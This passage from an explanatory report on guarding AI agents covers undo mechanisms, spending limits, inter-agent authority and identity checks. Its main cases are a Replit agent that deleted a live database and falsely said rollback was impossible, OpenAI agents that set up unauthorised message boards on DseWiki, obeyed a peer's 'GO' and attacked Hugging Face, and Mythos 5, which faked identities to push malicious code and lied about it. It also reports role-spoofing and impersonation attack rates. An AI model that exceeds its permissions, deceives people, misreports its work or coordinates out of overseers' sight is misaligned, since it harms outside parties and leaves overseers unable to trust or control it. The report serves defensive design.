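Delayed sending gives the owner some of the same protection for actions that reach other people. The harness accepts the email or payment but holds it for a set time, during which the owner can cancel. The "undo send" button in many email programs works this way. A delay is only useful if someone is likely to notice the mistake before the delay ends. Ten seconds might be enough to catch a wrong name, but it may take a day to discover that an invoice is false.

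There are three main ways to recover after an action takes effect. A backup restores an earlier copy of the data. A transaction groups several changes so that either all take effect or none do, which prevents a crash from leaving accounts half updated. A compensating action, such as a refund or a cancellation, offsets the original action.

| Action | Before it takes effect | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
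| Change or delete the firm's records | Dry run on a copy | Restore a backup; a transaction can also cancel changes it hasn't yet made final |
| Pay a supplier | Delay | Ask for a refund |
| Order goods | Delay | Cancel or return them, if the seller agrees |
| Give someone access to a folder | Delay | Withdraw access, but not the files they have copied |
| Send or publish a message | Delay | Send a correction |
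| Send a password in a web request | Dry run without network access | Change the password |
| Send a customer's tax number in a web request | Dry run without network access | Warn the customer |

Backups and transactions can undo changes only to data the firm controls. If one task pays a supplier and updates the accounts, undoing the update won't bring the money back. The harness should therefore record the payment as pending before it contacts the bank, so that a crash doesn't leave a payment unrecorded.

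After sending an email, a firm can delete the copy in its own sent folder. Some email systems can also withdraw the recipient's copy if they control both mailboxes and nobody has opened the message. Once someone has read the email, they may already have forwarded it or acted on it, and the firm can't make them forget it, just as cancelling the keyboard sale couldn't make Usman forget where Robb lived.

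The same is true of data that an agent has read. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that users can withdraw an agent's access later, but there is "no taking back" what it has already seen.

Wu and colleagues found signs of this limit when they tested YoloFS, a system that shows an agent what each command changed and lets it undo the changes. In another set of 682 tasks, some of which involved leaking passwords or other secrets, harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval at all. The difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the researchers' explanation that an agent can restore a file but can't take back a secret it has sent.

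Compensating actions can also do harm. Muse tried to repair the failed sale by apologizing to Usman, but the apology added another false statement in Robb's name. A refund sent to the wrong account would be a second loss. The invoice agent should therefore need the same permission for a correction or refund as for any other email or payment.

### Backups and the Replit deletion

Even when an action can be undone, the agent may say that it can't. In 2025, for example, a Replit agent deleted SaaStr's live database and wrongly claimed that a rollback was impossible. If the company had believed the agent, it might have started re-entering months of records by hand or discarded the data it needed for the restore.

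UT Austin lists two failures in this case that an approval system could have addressed. Nobody saw the exact database change before it ran, and the agent's account was the only record of what happened. A bound approval would have shown a person the destructive command during the code freeze. A separate log that the agent couldn't edit would have shown what the command did.

The agent's statement about recovery needed the same kind of check. Someone could have tested it by trying the restore on a spare copy of the database, without risking the live one. A firm should run this test before an accident happens, because an untested backup may be incomplete or unreadable.

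The agent also mustn't be able to delete the backups. If the invoice agent's credential gives access to both the accounts and their backup, one mistaken command could erase both. The backup may also be out of date. If the firm backs up the accounts every night and the agent deletes them at four in the afternoon, the firm will lose that day's entries unless it has a separate log of them.

### Spending and rate limits

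A firm that can't prevent or undo a mistake can still limit how often it happens. A spending limit caps the money an agent can pay out in a period, and a rate limit caps the number of actions it can take. Both work even if no one recognises an individual payment or email as wrong.

The greatest possible loss is roughly the limit multiplied by the time before someone notices the problem. With a limit of €5,000 a day, a fraud that goes unnoticed for 22 working days could cost €110,000. A limit of €4,000 a month for each supplier would cap the loss from one false supplier at €4,000 over the same month. For emails, a limit of 20 an hour and a check every four hours would allow at most 80 faulty messages.

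An agent can also stay under a limit by splitting an action. If payments over €2,000 need approval, the agent could pay the €2,640 invoice in two payments of €1,320, perhaps to finish the task after the owner fails to answer. The harness should therefore apply the approval limit to the total of all payments for the same invoice.

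## How agents communicate and whose authority a message carries

The invoice agent has asked the purchasing department's agent whether the firm placed an order. Suppose the reply is "Yes, and the owner has approved the payment." The unrequested claim about approval could lead the invoice agent to treat a large payment as approved when the harness has no record of an approval. The firm therefore needs rules about which agents can exchange messages and what a message can change.

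### Direct messages, delegation and shared stores

Agents can message each other directly. Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, gives agents from different developers a common format for doing so. One agent publishes a description of the jobs it can do, another sends it a task, and the first reports its progress and returns the results. The format doesn't settle whether the receiving agent should follow the instructions in a message.

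An agent can also delegate part of its task to a sub-agent. The invoice agent might give a sub-agent forty scanned invoices and ask for the totals. The delegating agent writes the sub-agent's instructions, and in many systems it also chooses the sub-agent's tools and files.

Agents can also communicate through a shared store, such as a folder, a common memory or a wiki. The writing agent doesn't have to name a recipient or even know there will be one. If the invoice agent saves "this supplier always rounds up" in a folder that the purchasing agent searches, it has created an artefact and sent a message in the same call.

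In 2026, agents in OpenAI's tests found ways to communicate without permission, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the communication often began when one agent left a note or file in an outside system for its own later use. Other agents found the note and realised they could use the same place to collaborate.

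A permission to keep private notes should therefore not cover a shared store. The harness can decide which rule applies by checking who can read the location. An entry is a private note if only the agent's own later sessions can read it. Otherwise, the harness should treat it as a message to everyone else who can. Separate runs of the same agent on different tasks count as different readers, because OpenAI's agents were often copies of one model. The firm also has to repeat the check when it shares an existing folder, since sharing turns every old note in it into a message.

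### The posts on DseWiki

In May 2026, AI agents began using DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, as a message board, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents asked each other for answers to their tasks, pooled results and shared ways around their restrictions. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found the posts in August and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

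Published counts of the agents' posts and edits vary. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters) reports more than 15,000 edits, while SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts. The researchers' figure is 18,000, which may include posts on other wikis. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that the agents used 3,700 different names, but one agent could have used several, so this isn't a count of agents.

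The researchers believe the agents were doing a web-lookup task, for which they could read the internet but were not supposed to write to it. Clark (2026), who works at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, quotes this part of their report in *Import AI 472*. Fortune (2026) also reports that these agents had permission to use the web, unlike the group that attacked Hugging Face. Reading DseWiki was therefore probably within their scope, while posting there and coordinating with other agents were not.

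After the wiki's moderator began removing pages in June, the agents kept communicating by creating backup pages and telling each other where to find them. A firm that finds unauthorised messages in a shared store needs to withdraw the agents' access as well as delete the messages.

Before the researchers published, OpenAI said it could not respond to a report it had not seen. It then confirmed that its agents had written to several websites. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the full statement, in which OpenAI said it had considered the episode similar to cases of misalignment it had already disclosed. OpenAI also said that the industry lacks a clear standard for reporting such cases and promised to publish a framework.

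The researchers found attempts to tamper with the website, which Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London called attempted hacking. OpenAI disagreed. Four people told Reuters that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen OpenAI's investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It is unclear when OpenAI learned of the posts. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's statement gives no date. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when.

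An agent that posts in public needs permission from the site's owner as well as from its principal, so OpenAI's permission alone would not have been enough on some sites. Wikipedia lets bots edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves. *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (Wikimedia Foundation, 2026) describes edits that the foundation attributes to OpenAI's agents, for which nobody had sought approval. Almost all were test edits in areas set aside for practice, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool in a way the foundation considers potentially malicious.

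The foundation also found that agents had left notes about their tasks in a public note-taking tool, but it saw no sign that this led to coordination. These agents did much the same thing as those that started message boards elsewhere. The difference was whether other agents found the notes and replied, which the agent that wrote them could not control.

### Authority has to come from a principal

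A message from another agent is information unless a principal has given it authority. Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, tool results likewise have no authority unless a higher-level instruction, such as one from the user, delegates it to them.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on his company's internal wiki, which gives the page some authority. But an attacker has added instructions to turn off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. OpenAI wants the model to ask the user whether he meant these instructions before it does anything. Delegated authority therefore covers only what the principal could reasonably have intended.

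As with saved memories, the harness can undermine this rule by giving a message the wrong role. OpenAI's user role is also a catch-all for other data, and if the harness puts the purchasing agent's reply there, nothing formally distinguishes it from the owner's words. The harness should instead enter the reply as a tool result labeled with the sender's name.

The table shows how the invoice agent could treat four messages.

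| Message | How to treat it | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent writes, "We ordered this paper." | As information to check against the accounts | Nothing new |
| The purchasing agent writes, "Pay invoice 3107 today." | As a request | Nothing beyond what the owner has already allowed |
| The purchasing agent writes, "The owner approved invoice 3107." | As a report that approval was given | Nothing until the harness finds the approval |
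| The owner writes, "Use the delivery dates purchasing gives you." | As an instruction that delegates authority | Following the purchasing agent on delivery dates only |

The request in the second row can create a confused deputy. The purchasing agent has no right to make payments, but the invoice agent does, so a harness that checks only the invoice agent's permissions would let the payment through. One solution is for the harness to record who asked for each action and allow only what both agents may do:

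P_request = P_sender ∩ P_receiver

The purchasing agent has no permission to make payments, so P_request doesn't include them either. The invoice agent can still pay the invoice if the owner's request covers it. But it is hard to tell which request led to a payment, because both requests are in the context when the model proposes the call. A firm could avoid the problem by having the invoice agent accept only questions and facts from other agents, not requests for payment.

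### A relayed approval for €2,640

Invoice 3107 is for €2,640, so the owner has to approve the payment. The purchasing agent could mistakenly report an approval as follows:

1. On Monday, the purchasing agent asks the owner whether to keep buying paper from this supplier. The owner answers, "Yes, that's fine."
2. The purchasing agent saves this as "Owner has approved the paper supplier."
3. On Wednesday, the invoice agent asks about invoice 3107. The purchasing agent finds its note and replies that the owner has approved the payment.
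4. The invoice agent's harness adds the reply to the context as a tool result.
5. The invoice agent proposes the payment. The harness looks for an approval of this exact payment and finds none.
6. The harness asks the owner and shows the purchasing agent's reply next to the amount and the account number.

The owner approved a supplier, and two rounds of summarising turned this into approval of a payment. Nobody lied or attacked the firm. Checking the sender would not have helped, because the message really did come from the purchasing agent.

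Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets a similar rule. If an agent relays an approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that approval was given. The rule is sensible, but the check at step 5 works even if the model doesn't follow it.

The rule adds an unnecessary prompt when the owner really has approved the payment. The purchasing agent could avoid this by sending the approval's reference number, which the invoice agent's harness would look up in a log that neither agent can edit. If the record matches the payment, the money can go out without another prompt. Any agent can safely pass on the number, since the harness relies on the record and not on the message.

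### What a sub-agent may receive

An agent can pass on only permissions it holds, and a sub-agent should receive only those its part of the task requires:

P_sub ⊆ P_parent ∩ P_subtask

If the sub-agent starts another sub-agent, the same rule applies, so permissions can shrink along the chain but never grow. The harness has to enforce this rule. Deep Agents doesn't enforce it when a developer writes separate file rules for a sub-agent.

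OpenAI requires an agent that delegates work to keep its sub-agents, and any they start, within the same scope. The sub-agents must also respect later changes, including requests to stop. If the owner cancels the morning's payments, stopping only the invoice agent would leave its sub-agents running. The harness therefore needs a record of every sub-agent and a way to stop them all.

When an agent with a spending limit starts sub-agents, the harness should deduct every payment from one shared budget. If the invoice agent has a budget of €5,000 and starts three sub-agents with copies of its scope, each copy includes the €5,000 limit. Together, the sub-agents could then spend €15,000 without any of them exceeding its own limit.

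Models often grant sub-agents more access than they need. ClawArena-Team, a benchmark by Xiong and colleagues (2026), tests how well a main agent manages sub-agents over several rounds of professional work. The main agent has to create the sub-agents and choose each one's tools, the files it can open and the type of material it handles. The benchmark combines five measures into one score:

Score = C × (T + R + F + M)/4

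C is the share of tasks completed. T and F are the precision of the tool and file permissions, R is compliance with read-only limits, and M is how often the main agent chose a sub-agent suited to the material. *From Procedures to Permissions* reports these results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B before the training in skills described earlier:

45.0% × (59.9% + 96.1% + 35.4% + 82.8%)/4 = 30.8%

Only about a third of the file access the model granted was necessary. Perfect file permissions would raise the combined score only to 38.1%, so that score partly hides the problem. A firm that uses such a benchmark to choose a model should check permission precision separately.

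Training the model on Chain-of-Agents, a set of examples of agents collaborating, slightly raised the share of tasks it completed, to 48.1%, but lowered the precision of its file permissions from 35.4% to 22.4%. Training on ToolMind, a collection of tool-use records, had a similar effect. Training on either set doesn't teach a model which permissions a sub-agent needs. Leading commercial models may do better.

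### The message board before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were allowed to attack the test's target programs and install software packages from an internal service. They were not allowed to use the internet, attack real companies or communicate with each other. OpenAI does let some agents communicate during training and in its products, but only about a shared task and through a dedicated tool.

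The agents found a way to leave each other messages anyway. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, examined what followed in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small fraction exchanged messages this way.

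Most of the agents that used it seem to have been stuck. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, some of which were impossible. OpenAI also believes the agents' habit of seeking out others carried over from training in which they were supposed to collaborate. This is plausible, but OpenAI doesn't report a comparison with a model that had no such training.

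Instructions spread from agent to agent on the board. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agent runs that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received an assignment that originated with the coordinator. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%.

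False information spread the same way. Some agents had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would check how they had found each answer. They shared this on the board, and many agents spent days looking for ways to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't have.

An agent can treat a peer's message as approval. In one exchange, an agent that was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems recognised that this was unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent called the message "GO authorization" and continued. The second agent could not authorise the attack, since it had no permission to attack Hugging Face either.

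Other agents refused. Some read the board, judged the activity unethical and left. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this needed explicit consent. Agents responded differently to the same kind of message, so a firm can't count on its own agent to refuse.

### How far an instruction can spread

The size of the audience strongly affects how far a harmful instruction can spread. Suppose each agent that follows the instruction passes it on to k others, each of which follows it with probability q. The number of new followers is then multiplied by kq each round. With invented figures, if q is 2% and each agent messages five others, kq is 0.1 and the instruction soon dies out. If each agent instead posts it on a board with 100 new readers, kq is 2, and one initial follower leads to 32 new followers in the fifth round. Growth slows once most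 readers have seen the instruction. A firm may not know q, but it can keep k small by limiting who can read each store.

*When Agents Talk* (2026) analysed more than 228,000 posts from seventeen days on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers classified the posts with the help of a language model and checked high-risk samples by hand. They found that 18.28% were toxic, manipulative or malicious, including attempts to steal credentials and to get agents to install untrusted skills. An agent that read ten posts at random would have about an 87% chance of seeing at least one of these. Many of them may have been merely rude, and the figures measure agents' exposure to such posts rather than how many agents did what a post told them to do.

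The Hugging Face records show agents following each other's instructions, but they also can't establish how often agents do this in general. The agents that used the board had chosen to join it, many had impossible tasks, and they ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. In a later test, OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT harness and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. The test didn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the instructions, or measure how the agents responded to each other's messages.

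### What remains disputed about the Hugging Face case

OpenAI and the outside investigators emphasise different motives. OpenAI says a primary driver of the incident was agents looking online for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Both accounts describe cheating, and both motives may have been present among the 700 agents involved.

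Critics also question how independent the investigation was. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, which excluded a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and could remove non-public information from the report. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford argued that these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible, according to Nolan. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings and say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised what it did, though always on a small scale.

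OpenAI accepts that the incident should never have happened and that its agents are not careful enough about whom they collaborate with. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their original task, even when another agent is persuasive. It is also isolating its test environments more strictly and monitoring more of them. Similar isolation for the invoice agent would mean that the purchasing agent answers questions through one logged channel and that the two agents share no folder both can write to.

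## How one agent can impersonate another and how identity is checked

The purchasing agent now answers the invoice agent's questions through one logged channel. The firm still needs to know that the messages in that channel come from the purchasing agent, because a thief who impersonates a trusted sender gets that sender's authority.

### Six forms of impersonation

Impersonation means presenting a message or action as coming from someone other than its real source. A check that stops one form of impersonation may not stop another.

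| Form | Example at the firm | Check that helps |
|---|---|---|
| A copied display name | A stranger in the firm's chat uses the owner's name | Compare the account's permanent ID |
| Text that imitates a turn in the conversation | A supplier's email contains text laid out like a request from the owner | Filter the text, or detect the model's confusion |
| A false service listing | A website presents itself as the purchasing department's agent | Check the listing's signature against a key the firm already holds |
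| A stolen credential | A thief copies the purchasing agent's access token | Tie the token to a key the thief doesn't have |
| An agent using its user's account without saying so | A customer gets an email that the owner seems to have typed | Use credentials that name both, and tell the customer |
| Invented people | An agent opens three accounts to recommend a supplier | Check the claim itself, however many accounts repeat it |

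### A copied name in a new channel

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines, memory and email accounts, and connected them to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

One researcher repeatedly asked an agent named Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and referred the requests to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to Chris. Ash noticed that the account's user ID had not changed and refused again. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash had none of the earlier conversation in its context. It relied on the name and the tone of the messages, and accepted the researcher as its owner. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory and tool settings, took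 a new name and reassigned administrative access.

A researcher later used the same method to tell Ash that a man with an invented name was threatening its owner. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole mailing list and to others outside it. Ash also tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, but couldn't because of an unrelated suspension.

Several researchers had tried to pass as the owner before one succeeded, and Shapira and colleagues report individual cases rather than success rates. Ash also ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and other models might have been harder to deceive. The study does show that an agent can stop treating an account as suspicious when it loses the earlier context.

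The researchers suggest adding the owner's permanent user ID to the agent's instructions, so the agent can compare it with the sender's ID in every channel. This works only on services that have such IDs. It also relies on the model to make the comparison, and these agents could edit their own instructions. A firm would do better to keep the ID in a file the agent can't change and have the harness make the comparison before the model sees the message.

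### Text that imitates the user's turn

An attacker doesn't need an account if the model mistakes part of an email for a message from the user. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, call this role spoofing. It can happen even when the harness has correctly entered the email as a tool result.

In principle, a model can always tell who sent a passage. The harness turns the conversation into one stream of tokens and puts a special marker, followed by the sender's role, before each message. Only the harness can insert a real marker. If an email contains the same characters, they become ordinary text tokens. The model can look back from the passage to the last real marker and read the role after it.

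Training doesn't necessarily teach a model to check where a message really came from, because less reliable methods also work on ordinary conversations. A model can guess the source from the content, since a short request usually comes from a user and a block of data from a tool. It can also rely on structural markers, but accept anything that looks like one. Both methods fail when somebody writes text to mislead the model.

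Edelman and colleagues tested attacks that combined a fake marker with text that sounded like a user. They built a test with five settings, including bank accounts, email and climate control. They drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool of ordinary requests, so a model had no reason to refuse the attacker's task as harmful. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5%.

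The researchers also used the office tasks in AgentDojo, an existing benchmark whose attacks are often openly malicious. Here they compared how often a model carried out a malicious task when the user asked for it and when it appeared in a tool result.

| Model | Planted rate as a share of the user rate | Followed when planted in a tool result | Followed when the user asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
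| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Claude Opus 5 refused most of the malicious tasks, about equally often from either source, so it was judging the request and hardly considering who had made it. That does little to protect the firm, because whether a request to pay an invoice is harmless depends on whether it comes from the owner.

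These rates are probably higher than a firm would see in practice. The researchers let the attacker put any text into a tool result, and no tool filtered out characters that resembled markers. A harness can easily add such a filter, which would remove the fake structure but leave the wording that sounds like a user.

Different cues mislead different models. In a simpler test, the researchers asked each model whether a given snippet came from a tool. Text with a misleading style hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers did. GPT-5.4 was wrong more often about misleading content than about fake markers alone.

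Training against one cue can also push a model towards relying on the other. The researchers trained a very small model on artificial conversations, and at first it relied on content. After training against misleading content, it resisted that attack but began to accept fake markers. They then trained a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, against each cue separately. Training against fake markers gave no protection against misleading content. Training against misleading content raised accuracy to only 36.2% on a few kinds of fake marker, and didn't help with imitations of the model's own format. A model trained to resist one kind of injection may therefore still be vulnerable to another.

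Their defence uses the fact that the harness always knows the true role of each message. It works as follows:

1. The researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether the model is treating each token as tool output.
2. They train it on conversations made of random tokens, so the probe can't learn to rely on what a message says.
3. While the agent works, the probe checks each tool result as the model reads it.
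4. If the model appears to treat part of a tool result as the user's words, the system flags that part as an attack.

The probes almost perfectly separated clean conversations from attacks they had not seen in training. They also outperformed classifiers trained on real injections when both were limited to wrongly flagging at most 1% of clean text. Asking the model who had sent each passage worked until the attacker added an instruction to lie.

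The probe needs access to the model's activations. A firm that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have that access, so it would depend on the model's developer to run the probe. The probe also misses any injection that the model correctly recognises as tool output but obeys anyway.

### Claims of authority in ordinary words

An attacker may also just claim to have authority. Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this in the *TAMAS* benchmark, using groups of four agents working in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The benchmark has 300 attacks of six types. In the 50 impersonation attacks, they added a phrase such as "As requested by the admin..." to a harmful request.

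Averaged over ten models, these attacks succeeded 82% of the time when the agents chose which of them should act next, about 80% when they took turns in a fixed order, and 78% when one agent directed the others.

It is unclear how much the false claim contributed. Harmful instructions without it succeeded about 68% of the time in the first arrangement and 82% in the last, although those attacks used different requests and tools. Some agents also carried out actions they had recognised as harmful. One noted that a request to delete every quiz record might be malicious, then deleted them. The models tested are old, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash among the strongest. The harmful request arrived in the user's message, so the benchmark doesn't measure what happens when one agent lies to another about its authority.

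In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent resisted a cruder version of the same trick. A researcher sent it tags marking the sender as an administrator or the agent's safety settings as off. The agent refused more than 14 variations and pointed out that "fake authority tags don't grant authority." But the researcher asked for things such as instructions for stealing a car, which the model had good reason to refuse from anyone. Edelman and colleagues got their high success rates with requests that would have been fine from the real user.

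### Stolen tokens on Moltbook

An attacker can impersonate an agent by stealing its credentials, without imitating its behavior. Moltbook gave each agent a token that let it post and send messages. In February 2026, the security company Wiz reported that a misconfigured database had exposed about 1.5 million of these tokens, along with private messages between agents and about 35,000 email addresses. Anyone who copied a token could have acted as that agent, and Moltbook's software could not have detected it. Moltbook secured the database within hours of learning about the problem. Wiz's report shows that attackers could have impersonated agents, but not that anyone did.

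Wiz also found that only about 17,000 people were behind the 1.5 million registered agents. Even without stolen tokens, a reader of the site who saw fifty agents agree could not tell whether one person or fifty had set them up.

### The invented supporters of a code change

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, discovered in July 2026 that an agent had invented people to get what it wanted. The agents in the test had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

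According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project whose maintainers were not involved in the test. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* adds that the fake accounts endorsed the change and that the agent timed some endorsements to look independent. After a GitHub user publicly identified the malware, the agent rewrote the code's history and claimed it had included the file by accident.

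These accounts all had valid logins, so checking credentials would not have exposed them. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party opens many accounts to look like many people. An endorsement is evidence only if it is independent. Suppose a maintainer thinks a stranger's code is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and that each independent endorsement triples the odds that it is safe. Three independent endorsements would raise the odds from 1:1 to 27:1. If the code's author controls all three endorsing accounts, the odds should stay at 1:1, because the author would endorse the code even if it were harmful. Judging the code itself protected the maintainer.

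Agents in separate runs also found each other through GitHub and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so an agent could have several names or share one with other agents. An account name doesn't reliably show which agent is acting unless the firm controls who can create accounts and who holds the passwords.

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, most of them in one sustained effort by a single agent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and warns that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or to leave outsiders alone.

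It is also disputed whether the agent knew its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it targeted were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) therefore treats the case as a failure of the model's alignment as well as of the test's security.

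Other models behaved similarly in these simulations, but perhaps less often. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that Anthropic restarted the original run from a chosen point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

### Signed messages and signed agent descriptions

The purchasing agent's harness can prove where a message comes from with a digital signature. The harness holds a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign, while anyone with the public key can check the result. For a message m:

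σ = Sign(private key, m)

Verify(public key, m, σ) = 1 if the signature σ matches, and 0 if it doesn't

If somebody changes a single digit of m, the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes.

The signed text needs to include the recipient as well as the message. Otherwise, someone could forward a genuine "yes" to a different agent, and the signature would still be valid. It also needs the time and a one-time number, because without them a thief could record a genuine answer and send it again next month with its signature still valid.

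Two agents could instead check each other's messages with a shared secret. But ten agents would need 45 secrets, one for every two agents, compared with ten key pairs. Either agent could also have written any message the secret confirms, so a log of those messages wouldn't prove which one did.

The harness should hold the private key where the model can't read it, so that an email can't make the model reveal it. An email can still cause the model to write something false, which the harness will then sign.

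Signatures can also expose a false listing. Agent2Agent, the open protocol for messages between agents, lets developers sign an agent's published description. Before the invoice agent contacts a new service, its harness can go through these steps:

1. It downloads the description, which gives the agent's name, web address and the jobs it can do.
2. It finds out which key signed the description.
3. It looks for that key in a list kept by the firm.
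4. It checks the signature, and that the web address in the description is the one it is about to contact.

Step 3 provides most of the protection. A thief can write a description in the purchasing agent's name, create a new key pair and sign the description with it. If the harness accepts whatever key comes with the description, the check will pass, but it will prove only that the thief signed the description.

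### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

The signature identifies the purchasing agent but doesn't show which person it is working for. Many systems give an agent its user's own token, so the agent's requests appear to the service to come from the user. Similarly, when Muse wrote "yep I'm here!" in its user's name, the message appeared to the buyer to come from the user.

OAuth Token Exchange, which the internet standards body IETF published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a token name both. The standard distinguishes impersonation, where a service can't tell the agent from the user, from delegation, where the agent acts for the user under its own name. A delegated token for the purchasing agent would come about like this:

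1. The head of purchasing logs in, and the firm's authorisation server gives her a token.
2. The purchasing agent's harness sends the server her token and the agent's own token.
3. The server checks both, and checks that she has allowed this agent to act for her.
4. It issues a new token with her as the subject and the agent as the actor. The token works only with the invoice agent and expires in five minutes.

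The invoice agent's harness can then apply her rights and the agent's limits separately, and the log shows that software sent the message.

If the task passes through several agents, the token can also list the earlier ones. RFC 8693 treats that list as information only and requires services to base access on the subject and the current actor. A payment service that follows the standard therefore won't check whether the agent that started the request has the right to make payments. If that agent lacks the right, the firm's authorisation server has to leave it out of the token it issues.

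The token must also limit what the agent can do. RFC 9396, from 2023, replaces a broad permission such as "payments" with a structured description of the requested action. One example in the standard is a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant's account. For invoice 3107, the description would give the supplier, the account number and €2,640. The bank would then reject a payment of €2,652 under that token. RFC 9396 doesn't limit how often a token can be used, so the bank also has to refuse a second payment.

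Most OAuth tokens work for anyone who holds them, as Moltbook's did. The RFC 9449 standard ties a token to a private key, and each request must include fresh proof that the sender has the key. A thief who copied the firm's database of tokens could not use them if the keys were stored elsewhere.

### NIST and IETF work on agent identity

These standards were written for apps and servers, and standards bodies are still working out how to apply them to agents. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Shapira and colleagues note that it prioritises agent identity, authorisation and security. In the same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre asked for comments on a project to test existing identity standards with agents in businesses, but neither step created binding requirements.

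The IETF's WIMSE working group is developing ways to let running programs prove their identities to each other across different companies' systems. Another IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on signatures that would let a website verify which company operates an automated visitor. If the operator of the agents posting on DseWiki had signed their requests this way, the wiki's moderator might have known whose agents they were without waiting for researchers to trace them.

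An individual draft from 2026, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, proposes treating an agent as another kind of running program and combining WIMSE identities with OAuth. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. Reusing existing standards lets companies use software they already have. But an ordinary program does what its code specifies, whereas an agent can do something different after reading an email, so verifying that the right program is running is less help in predicting what an agent will do next.

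### One message from the purchasing agent

The invoice agent asks whether the firm ordered the paper on invoice 3107. The purchasing agent's reply passes through these steps:

1. The purchasing agent's model writes, "Yes, we ordered this on 2 October, for €2,640."
2. Its harness adds the sender, the recipient, the time and the one-time number from the question, then signs the whole message.
3. The harness attaches a token that names the head of purchasing and the purchasing agent. The token permits answering questions about orders and nothing else.
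4. The invoice agent's harness looks up the purchasing agent's public key in the firm's list and checks the signature.
5. It checks that the message is for this agent, is recent and answers a question it really asked.
6. It checks who issued the token, when it expires, and that the agent named in it is the one that signed the message.
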